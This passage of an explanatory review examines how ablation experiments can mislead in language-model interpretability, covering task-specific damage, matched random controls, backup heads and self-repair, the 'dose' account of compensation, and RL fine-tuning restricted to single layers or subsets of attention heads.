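Damage that affects only one task can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They removed its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing some transistors stopped only one game, but it would be wrong to conclude that these are, for example, "Donkey Kong transistors", because the chip's transistors implement simple operations, such as addition, that any program may use. Which game fails is only indirect evidence of what a transistor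 does, and the pattern may not hold for a fourth game.

Testing on a narrow set of benchmarks can lead to the same mistake with language models. In two smaller Llama models, Bair and colleagues found that removing one head cut accuracy to about the level of guessing on both WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU, which has a similar format. Three general benchmarks were unaffected. The researchers concluded that the head probably supports this kind of multiple-choice question, whatever the subject. Without the MMLU result, they might have concluded that they had located the hazardous knowledge.

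Establishing what a component computes takes other evidence, and some exists for two of the maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that one head tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Removing just these two heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points. But they are not sufficient for good performance. In preliminary experiments, models that kept their task-specific heads but lost most of the others performed poorly.

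### Comparing tasks

To test whether the damage was specific, Bair and colleagues removed five heads for each of four abilities in six Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the effect on the target ability with the average effect on four general benchmarks. The table gives the range across the six models, with the benchmark effects in percentage points.

| Target ability | Fall in target ability | Fall in general average |
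|---|---|---|
| Maths (GSM8K) | 22.8 to 60.5 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Code (MBPP) | 6.9 to 49.0 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 21.8 to 80.0 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17.4 to 32.7 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The contrast is large for maths and less consistent for code. The swearing scores come from only twelve prompts and vary a lot between runs.

Neuropsychologists would call each row a single dissociation, in which a lesion impairs one ability and spares another. The usual worry is that the impaired ability was more fragile, so almost any damage would have impaired it first. For example, a single slip can ruin a long GSM8K solution, while a multiple-choice question may tolerate some noise. Two results from Bair and colleagues partly address this worry. The heads they found with GSM8K also mattered for Arithmetic, which doesn't require long solutions, and ablating heads they found with Arithmetic lowered GSM8K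 by 37.2 points. Both results would be hard to explain by answer length.

A double dissociation is a more general answer. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 for a pair of lesions where one impairs ability X and spares ability Y, and the other does the reverse. If X were merely more fragile than Y, the lesion that impaired Y should have impaired X too. For maths and code, the test would be to ablate the maths heads and measure code performance, then ablate the code heads and measure maths performance.

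Even a double dissociation doesn't show what the components compute. In the simulated chip, some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, but none of them was dedicated to a game.

### Matched random controls

A matched random control applies the same ablation to randomly chosen components that match the tested ones in type, number and size, and preferably come from the same layers. It estimates the general damage from removing that much of the network. Bair and colleagues ran a simple version by removing five random attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B.

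| Benchmark | Five identified heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −40.6 | −6.0 |
| Arithmetic | −60.2 | +0.9 |
| MBPP | −11.7 | −1.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | −15.9 | −2.7 |

The identified heads came from GSM8K for the maths benchmarks and from MBPP for the code benchmarks. General damage from losing five heads can account for about 6 points of the 40.6-point fall on GSM8K and for none of the fall on Arithmetic. The control covers only one model, and the paper describes the control heads only as random. If heads in some layers matter more than others, as the universal heads suggest, a control that draws from all layers could underestimate the general damage.

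Testing whether heads are specific to a task requires both a random control and a comparison across tasks. Removing a universal head, which every task needs, does far more harm than removing a random one, so the random control wouldn't show that the head is universal, but tests on other tasks would. If a task is so fragile that removing any five heads ruins it, other tasks may survive the same ablation, which makes the damage look specific. The random control would then show that the choice of heads was irrelevant.

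*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses a stricter control. The researchers taught frozen language models simple operations on strings of digits, such as shifting every digit one place to the left, by training a short block of input vectors for each operation. They then stopped the heads that attended most to a block from attending to it, and did the same to random sets of heads in the same layers. A set counted as necessary only if blocking it lowered the rate at which the operation's effect appeared by at least 50 points, this drop exceeded the 95th percentile for the random sets by at least 30 points, and the result passed a significance test.

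In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, sets of sixteen or fewer heads met this standard in three of nine cases, where a case is one skill from one training run. Each of the three sets contained four heads. Blocking them lowered the score by 50.4 to 97.8 points, while the 95th percentile of the drop from blocking random sets never exceeded 2.8 points. Sets met the standard in two of nine cases in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and in none of three in the 7-billion-parameter model. The control therefore supports the claim that a handful of heads reads a few of the skills, but not that this holds for all of them.

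The test also needs enough random sets to be able to reach significance. With $n$ sets, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, and correcting for $m$ tests multiplies it by $m$. The original plan had 100 sets for nine cases, so the smallest possible corrected p-value was $9/101 \approx 0.089$, and no effect could have been significant at 0.05. The researchers noticed this before the study and used 400 sets, which lowered the minimum to about 0.022.

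### Readable information that the model does not need

The same study illustrates the difference between finding information in a network and showing that the network uses it. The researchers trained a sparse linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a few coordinates of the residual stream at the equals sign before the answer. They then replaced the coordinates the probe relied on most, up to 256 at once, with their mean values. Accuracy on the skill did not change in any of 32 cases.

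Restoration gave different results. When two skills ran together and one was lost, the researchers copied in residual-stream activations from a context where the lost skill still worked. In the three smaller models, this raised accuracy by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cases. In 18 of those 19, accuracy was also at least 10 points higher than when they copied activations from a context with the wrong skill.

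The two experiments changed different things, so together they don't establish an OR model, in which the copied state is sufficient and the readable coordinates are not necessary. The transplants replaced whole activation vectors, often at the digits rather than the equals sign, while the ablations changed selected coordinates at the equals sign in a model running one skill alone. In 12 of the 19 successful transplants, the copied state also came from a context whose answer determined the right answer to the new problem, so the transplant may have supplied more than the missing skill. Redundancy among the ablated coordinates is unlikely to explain the ablation results, because up to 256 were ablated together. However, the model could have held the same information in other coordinates or at other positions, or held it at the equals sign without using it.

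### Ablations that improve performance

An ablation can also raise performance, as it did for SmolLM3 on arithmetic. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, published in October 2026, reports that result from a search for heads whose removal helps. The researchers took three models with about 3 billion parameters and zeroed each head in turn on one set of examples. They kept the ten best candidates, tried all combinations of up to three, and tested the best combination on new examples. Accuracy rose in all twelve pairings of model and task.

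After SmolLM3's gain on arithmetic, the largest were Llama-3.2-3B's gains of 6.3 points on arithmetic and 5.2 on MBPP. The other nine were below 2.6 points. Some of these could individually be due to chance. For example, Qwen2.5-3B's 1.4-point gain on arithmetic is a net 14 questions out of 1,000. But if the changes were independent noise around zero, the probability that all twelve would be positive would be 1 in 4,096.

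The paper offers a possible explanation in a simplified model that learns two conflicting tasks. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ each be +1 or −1 at random. In one task the model sees $U$ and $V$ and should answer $bV$, ignoring $U$. In the other it sees $U$ and $W$ and should answer $aU + cW$. The model multiplies $U$ by the same weight $w$ in both tasks. If it handles $V$ and $W$ correctly, its average squared error over the two tasks is

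$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[w^2 + (w-a)^2\right]$$

The best compromise is $w = a/2$, which leaves an error of $a^2/4$ on each task. The paper proves that ordinary training can concentrate this conflicting weight in particular heads. Ablating those heads sets $w$ to zero, so the error on the $V$ task falls to zero and the error on the $W$ task quadruples to $a^2$. Ablation therefore helps one task at the expense of the other, even though training had found the best overall solution.

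The researchers do not claim that this mechanism explains the gains in the language models. If it does, the same ablations should harm some other task, and testing only the target task would not reveal that harm. Interference is also another reason to distrust an ablation with no net effect. A head may help with some questions and hurt on as many others, so a researcher should count both kinds of change before concluding that the head does nothing.

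## Redundancy and compensation

An ablation can also understate a component's importance when other components make up for its loss. Another component may be a duplicate that always does the same job, or a backup that contributes only, or mainly, after the first is removed. It may also be a counterweight that normally counteracts the first component's effect and weakens when that effect shrinks.

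Suppose component A adds 2 logits to the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Component B raises or lowers the lead by some amount, and the rest of the model adds 1.

| Role of B | B's contribution with A present | B's contribution with A ablated | Lead with A present | Lead with A ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
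| Duplicate | +2 | +2 | 5 | 3 |
| Backup | 0 | +1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Counterweight | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |

The model still gives the right answer in every row, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would see no effect. Measuring logits shows the full effect in the duplicate case, where the lead falls by 2. In the backup and counterweight cases, B's contribution changes within the same forward pass and compensates for part of the loss, so the lead falls by only 0.5. Because the drop is the same in both cases, the researcher needs to know what B did before the ablation to tell them apart.

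### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Kevin Wang and colleagues discovered backup attention heads while mapping the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses for indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Three heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Eight others, called backup name movers, do more of this copying when a researcher removes the first three.

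In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the intact model scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the heads' separate effects. The researchers also removed the name movers while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The margin then fell by 0.57 logits more than in the ordinary ablation, so the total drop without the backups' response was about 0.85 logits, three times as large.

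The backup heads were already active before any ablation, contributing 0.57 logits. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, report that backup heads can also move names in more general text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names there too. They suggest that both groups respond to the same cue, and that the name movers, which sit in earlier layers, usually act on it first. If so, the backups are ordinary name movers in later layers.

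### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model, Chinchilla 7B. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first. In one example, replacing attention layer 18's output made attention layer 20 contribute more. They called this compensation the Hydra effect.

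They also found that late MLPs often lower the score of the most likely token, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is removed. Two toy functions show how this differs from the Hydra effect. Suppose one component writes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$. In what they call erasure, the later component cancels $x$, so $f = -x$ and the output is always 0. In self-repair (the Hydra effect), the later component replaces $x$ when it is missing, so $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x = 0$, and the output is $u$ either way. Setting $x$ to zero changes the output in neither case.

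Both mechanisms operate in Chinchilla 7B. After ablations of early layers, most of the change comes from attention layers, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of it comes from MLPs that perform erasure. The two mechanisms together restore about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation is strongest, so that figure does not measure backups alone.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundancy. Chinchilla 7B compensates despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

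### Measuring self-repair

Rather than whole layers and factual prompts, Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair, their term for compensation, as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it brings that close to zero, a change of −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of what the head had supplied.

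Self-repair is a net figure. In the earlier example of total and direct effects, ablating A had a direct effect of −4 and a total effect of −3, so self-repair was 1, because C added 3 and B lost 2. Self-repair can likewise be zero when large changes cancel. Rushing and Nanda attribute negative self-repair for a helpful head to "downstream breakage", meaning that later components work worse without the head.

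They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of every model family they tested, but it was rarely complete. It also varied greatly from token to token. For the same head, later components sometimes restored far less than the head had supplied and sometimes restored more, in which case the model did better without the head. Some heads showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism or to follow simple rules.

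Some of it involves no other head or MLP. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with nothing after it except this step, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

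If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the 2% rescaling makes up 0.19 of the missing 0.5. On the tokens where one head in the small model Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect, the factor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, but they describe this both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. The two can differ considerably. In their example, the direct effect is 0.5 logits and the repair is 0.3, so normalisation would contribute 0.15 logits under the first description and 0.09 under the second. Their calculation uses the direct effect. They also cap each token's share between 0 and 100%, because the raw shares were often extreme, and they advise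 treating the result as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise size.

Another part comes from individual MLP neurons. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the single neuron that compensated most for one head restored 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens where that head mattered most. But different neurons compensated on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

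### Finding backups by co-ablation

Ablating heads one at a time ranks GPT-2 Small's backups little better than chance, as the comparison of replacement methods showed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that the problem can be worse than that. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as a component that does nothing, so no score based on these measurements can separate them. The paper's solution is to measure each head twice:

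1. Choose a primary set $S$, such as the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, ablate each remaining head $u$ alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole of $S$ and record the new logits.
4. With $S$ still ablated, ablate each $u$ as well and record the further change.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

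If $z_M$ stands for the logits when the components in $M$ are ablated, the score is

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gives it, averaged over prompts. A shift that raises every logit equally therefore counts for nothing, and changes to implausible tokens count for little.

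In the table at the start of this section, ablating the backup has no effect while A is present but lowers the lead by 1.5 once A is removed, so the backup's score is positive. Ablating the duplicate lowers the lead by 2 whether or not A is present, so its score is zero. Ablating the counterweight changes the lead by 1.5 while A is present but has no effect once A is removed, so its score is negative. Co-ablation can therefore distinguish cases that have the same value under the self-repair formula.

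On GPT-2 Small, a documented backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution score taken from the intact model alone. Most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. Without it, ranking heads by the effect in step 4 gave 76%, because heads that were important all along also rank highly. The method is better for shortlisting backups than for identifying them, since the top eight heads included four of the eight documented backups and the top twenty included six.

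The researchers tested whether removing any three heads would give the same result. They searched 5,000 random sets of three and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the output change. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the ranking fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When they held the normalisation factors fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance and the ranking improved to 98%.

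They also tested whether the selected heads compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers reduced performance by 0.90 logits more when the method's top eight heads were frozen. Freezing eight random heads instead made the reduction 0.27 logits larger, though this figure varied widely between draws.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score agreed in direction with independently measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which covered four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads completed a circuit for repeating earlier text better than adding random heads did, but it beat adding the model's own next-strongest induction heads in only five.

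The researchers also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers' output in the intact model. This ranking scored 93%, almost as high as co-ablation. The real backups were therefore active alongside the name movers before any ablation, so they are some way from the perfectly dormant case that the proof describes. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns measurements of one component at a time.

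### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that a later component responds to an earlier one by a fixed rule, which is the same in the intact model and the ablated one. In their account, ablation changes only the input to that rule, so apparent repair is not a reaction to damage. A single ablation can't distinguish a component that responds in proportion to the signal from one that switches on after a loss, so they varied the signal gradually.

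They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B to judge statements true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. For each model, they kept only the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured performance as the average logit of the tokens for the correct verdict minus the average logit of the tokens for the incorrect verdict.

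Let $a(x)$ be a component's activation on a statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. Their midpoint is $m$ and their difference is $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. Setting the component to dose $\lambda$ means giving it the value

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad \text{so any value } v \text{ has dose} \qquad \lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the component is unchanged. At $\lambda = 0$ it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at $\lambda = -1$ it takes its partner's value.

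Each of the usual ablations gives a dose on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose the dose. The invented head from earlier outputs 9 for singular subjects and 11 for plural ones. Mean ablation sets its output to 10, a dose of 0. Resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1, depending on the sentence drawn. Zero ablation gives a dose of −10 on a plural sentence, far beyond a complete inversion, and +10 on a singular one, where it multiplies the original signal by ten. In real data, the dose of a mean ablation also varies from pair to pair, because the formula divides the gap between the mean and the pair's midpoint by the pair's own difference, and both vary.

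In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's activation with its value on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. They then examined 81 later directions (single neurons, or directions in the outputs of heads and MLPs), selected from the weights alone because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they set the core to that dose, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. The contribution is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

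The proposed law is that the contribution of direction $r$ is a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the verdict, and $\gamma_r$ is how much of the core's signal passes through the direction, and with which sign. The paper calls a direction a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive.

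One neuron in Mistral has an own value of −0.39 and a slope of −0.40. It contributes −0.79 logits in the intact model, so it opposes the correct verdict. It contributes −0.39 when the core's information is removed and about zero when the core is inverted. Neutralising the core therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, which someone might call repair, although the neuron still pushes towards the wrong verdict.

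Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model.

The claim that 68 directions "follow the law" is stronger than the test supports. A direction counted if its contribution reliably changed with the dose, even if a straight line described the change poorly. The new doses also lay between the fitted ones, where joining the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response that a line approximates, not that a line is the best description. That may be enough for their main argument, because a gradual response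 is still evidence against a switch that is triggered only by a large loss. They claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, because the responses level off past full inversion, and zero ablation can easily fall outside that range.

They repeated the test on GPT-2 Small's name-moving circuit, using two of the three name movers as the core and 300 pairs of prompts. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the change can reach them. Seven of these followed the law, this time under a rule that also excluded strongly curved responses, and all seven had negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10 had a slope of −0.89, far steeper than the next steepest, −0.13. Earlier research had already shown that this head suppresses whatever name the model is about to predict.

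Two of the other three heads barely responded, and the third had a curved response. The third head receives the name movers' signal largely through the suppressing head. When the researchers included the suppressing head in the core, so that it could no longer respond freely, a straight line explained 97% of the variance in the third head's response, up from 41%.

### Standing opposition or many mechanisms

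The dose law is more compatible with the earlier view of self-repair, as noisy and involving several mechanisms, than summaries of the two suggest. The neurons that Rushing and Nanda describe as performing anti-erasure are counterweights, and McGrath and colleagues had already described compensation as roughly linear. The remaining disagreement is over whether standing opposition explains self-repair in general.

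Some of the noise probably arises because resample ablation gives a different dose each time. But ordinary text doesn't come in the matched true and false pairs needed to calculate a dose, so nobody has tested how much of the variation in Rushing and Nanda's million tokens differences in dose explain. The dose law also describes averages over hundreds of pairs, which could look orderly even if single tokens behaved erratically.

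Normalisation is a separate mechanism that the law doesn't replace. In the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in a later direction's contribution. However, they swapped one signal for another, and a swap need not shorten the residual stream as a deletion does. They say their result doesn't carry over to deletion.

The paper's use of the word "counterweight" is also a problem. A negative slope means only that a component contributes more as the core contributes less, which is equally true of a backup that steps in gradually. Another Mistral neuron has an own value of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and about 0.19 logits when the core is inverted, so it behaves like a backup. Judging by the fitted values, about a fifth of the 52 counterweights do not oppose the correct verdict in the intact model.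 Ahmad and colleagues label such cases hybrids. A fixed rule may well govern them, but they can't compensate by ceasing to oppose the correct verdict, because they don't oppose it in the intact model.

GPT-2 Small's backups look more like this than like counterweights. Five of the seven heads that followed the law are documented backups, and their slopes are negative. But the backups as a group already supported the right name in the intact model, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that ablating them had a larger effect after the name movers were gone. Ablating a counterweight should normally have a smaller effect once the component it opposes is gone. The suppressing head is a real counterweight, but it can be mistaken for a backup if the only evidence is a rise in its contribution. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* instead ranked heads by how much their direct support for the right name rose,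 that head repeatedly appeared in the top eight.

There is therefore good evidence that compensation often reflects connections already at work in the intact model, but not that those connections always oppose the removed component. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one main task at a single answer position and chose directions with recognisable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for a model's other components. The name-moving circuit is a useful second case, but it too ends in a choice between two words.

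### Which component to credit

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acts in the intact network or the circuit that compensates when that layer is ablated. They suggest drawing on theories of actual causality, which concern what caused a particular event. Suppose Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it, but Billy would have thrown one if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, yet she clearly broke it. Joseph Halpern's account correctly identifies her throw as the cause because it allows some facts to be held as they actually were. If we hold fixed that Billy didn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

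Freezing a backup at its output from the intact run does the same thing in a network. The name movers and the backups should each get credit only for what they contributed to the intact model's answer, which for the backups was 0.57 logits. The backups' extra 1.11 logits help explain why the model still works after the ablation.

Counterweights, unlike backups, should be left free to respond to the ablation. In the table, A adds 2 and causes B to subtract 1.5, and both effects occur in the intact run. A's net contribution is therefore 0.5, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Freezing B would credit A with the full 2 and leave out the 1.5 that B subtracts in response to A. For GPT-2 Small's name movers, the best single estimate may be the 0.85 logits lost when the researchers froze only the backups, because the suppressing head could still respond.

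The right measurement also depends on its purpose. A developer who wants to remove an ability needs to know what the model can still do afterwards, so ordinary ablation is the right measurement because it includes the effect of any backups. Someone who wants to know which parts produced an answer should look at the run without ablation. Rushing and Nanda add that mapping a circuit often requires deciding only whether a component matters at all. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation will seldom hide them, though it can lead researchers to misclassify borderline ones.

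### Why joint ablation cannot cover every combination

Ablating several components together reveals both duplicates and backups, and co-ablation keeps the number of runs manageable when the primary set is known. For GPT-2 Small, it takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact. But it finds only the heads that become more important when that set is removed. It would miss a backup for the backups until someone added the first backups to the primary set and repeated the scan.

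If nobody knows the primary set, the time needed to search for it grows quickly. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 487,344 sets of three. The scan of the intact model can be reused, and each further scan took about 3 seconds on one graphics processor, so trying every set of three would take about 16 days. The same search on Llama-3.1-8B, where each scan takes about 3 minutes, would take about a thousand years. Larger sets would take far longer, and testing sets of three cannot rule out a fourth head that could produce the behaviour alone.

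Larger ablations are also harder to interpret. They cause more general damage, so they need random controls of the same size, and they give later components inputs less like those in training. If the set includes a component that counteracts the others, removing it may raise performance and offset the loss from removing the rest. When an ablation has little effect, a researcher can learn more by also removing likely substitutes, starting with later components of the same type that receive the same signal.

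## Training only the component

The argument's third premise is that fine-tuning produces its gain through the component. The usual test is restricted training. A researcher takes the base model, freezes every weight outside the component, runs RL and compares the result with full fine-tuning. If $P_0$ is the base model's score, $P_{\text{full}}$ is the score after full fine-tuning and $P_S$ is the score after training only the component $S$, the recovered share is

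$$R(S) = \frac{P_S - P_0}{P_{\text{full}} - P_0}$$

A share of 0 means training the component alone gained nothing, and a share of 1 means it gained as much as full fine-tuning. The share can exceed 1, because training fewer weights sometimes works better. The share is unreliable when full fine-tuning gained little, because the denominator is then close to zero.

A high share shows that training can produce the gain by changing only this component, but not how full fine-tuning actually produced it, which is what the third premise is about.

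### Scattered weights and single layers

RL leaves many weights unchanged even when all of them are trainable. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models from before and after RL. Across ten models and seven training algorithms, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

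Training may have moved some of the weights counted as unchanged. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with between two and three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so if training moves a weight by 0.00005, rounding returns it to its old value. Changes that rounding removes can't affect the saved model. Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. This can miss changes to very small weights that rounding doesn't remove and that the model still uses.

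The researchers then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They ran full fine-tuning and listed the weights whose final values differed from their starting values. They then retrained the starting model with the same data, settings and number of updates, but updated only the listed weights. One experiment used PRIME, an RL algorithm that scores the steps of sampled answers. The other used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which is RL only in a loose sense because it learns from pairs of better and worse answers prepared in advance.

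With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, and the fully trained model scored 69.8%. With DPO, the restricted model averaged 41.9% over five tests and the fully trained model averaged 40.3%. If full training improved on the starting scores, the recovered share was above 1 in both cases.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the weights after seeing which ones full training had changed. If full training leaves a weight where it started, freezing that weight should make little difference. In the PRIME run, about 8% of the weights moved during training and later returned to their starting values. The restricted run does show that the model didn't need those temporary changes.

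Mukherjee and colleagues also report that 90.5% of the weights were the same in the two final PRIME models. But about 80% of the weights had to match, because one run froze them and the other left them unchanged. Nearly half of the other 20% or so, which both runs could change, ended up different, although the differences were all smaller than 0.0001.

The listed weights are also hard to call a component. They lie in nearly every weight matrix of every layer, in similar proportions, so the only way to describe the set is to list it. The list also depends partly on chance. When the researchers repeated a DPO run with a different random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% for random sets of the same size. A weight's presence on the list is therefore poor evidence that the gain required changing it.

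A layer is a more natural unit. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one layer at a time and calculated each layer's recovered share, which they call its layer contribution. Their experiments covered seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, three RL algorithms (GRPO and two relatives, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO), and tasks in maths, programming and multi-step decision-making. They found that training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full training and sometimes exceed it. The best layers were in the middle of the network, while those near the input and output contributed much less. The ranking of layers was similar across tasks, algorithms and models.

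Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that recovering the fully trained model's behaviour would require updating every layer, since RL had changed weights in every layer. If behaviour means the benchmark score, the single-layer results count against that suggestion. But the weight measurements and the single-layer scores are compatible, because full training spreads its changes over all the layers, and training one layer can produce a similar gain through different changes. A layer with a recovered share of 0.9 might therefore account for only a small part of what full training did. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a component's contribution more directly by undoing its update after full training, in robot-control models.

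### Half of the attention heads

Shi and colleagues ranked attention heads by gradient norm and trained different halves of the heads in the same models, so the scores for each half can be compared directly. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 maths problems, then tested them on 1,000 other problems from the same collection and on MATH-500, which they treat as out-of-distribution. In Qwen3-4B, half of the heads contain about 12% of the weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the recovered share in brackets.

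| Weights trained | 4B, same collection | 4B, MATH-500 | 1.7B, same collection | 1.7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 81.4 | 26.6 | 70.2 |
| All weights | 58.2 (1) | 88.2 (1) | 35.3 (1) | 73.6 (1) |
| All attention heads | 55.3 (0.82) | 86.0 (0.68) | 33.1 (0.75) | 74.2 (1.18) |
| Top half of heads | 56.9 (0.92) | 86.6 (0.76) | 36.7 (1.16) | 76.7 (1.91) |
| Random half | 53.3 (0.69) | 83.6 (0.32) | 38.6 (1.38) | 79.2 (2.65) |
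| Bottom half | 50.8 (0.53) | 84.1 (0.40) | 30.9 (0.49) | 73.6 (1.00) |

In the larger model, training only the top-ranked half of the heads gained 14.5 points on the first test, or 0.92 of the 15.8 points gained by full training. Training a random half recovered 0.69, so only the remaining 0.23 can count in favour of the ranking. A random control corrects an ablation result in the same way.

In the smaller model, the random half did better than the top half on both tests, and better than full training too. The control is also not perfectly matched, because Shi and colleagues drew the random half evenly from every layer, while the top half came from a single ranking of all the heads and could include more from some layers than others. A difference between the two may therefore reflect the choice of layers as well as heads.

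They ran the same comparison on following instructions and writing code. These are the scores on the out-of-distribution tests, IFBench for instructions and the introductory problems of APPS for code:

| Task and model | Base | All weights | All heads | Top half | Random half | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 1.7B | 17.7 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Instructions, 4B | 21.0 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 25.3 | 25.4 |
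| Code, 1.7B | 33.6 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 33.9 |
| Code, 4B | 46.3 | 43.6 | 47.9 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 47.0 |

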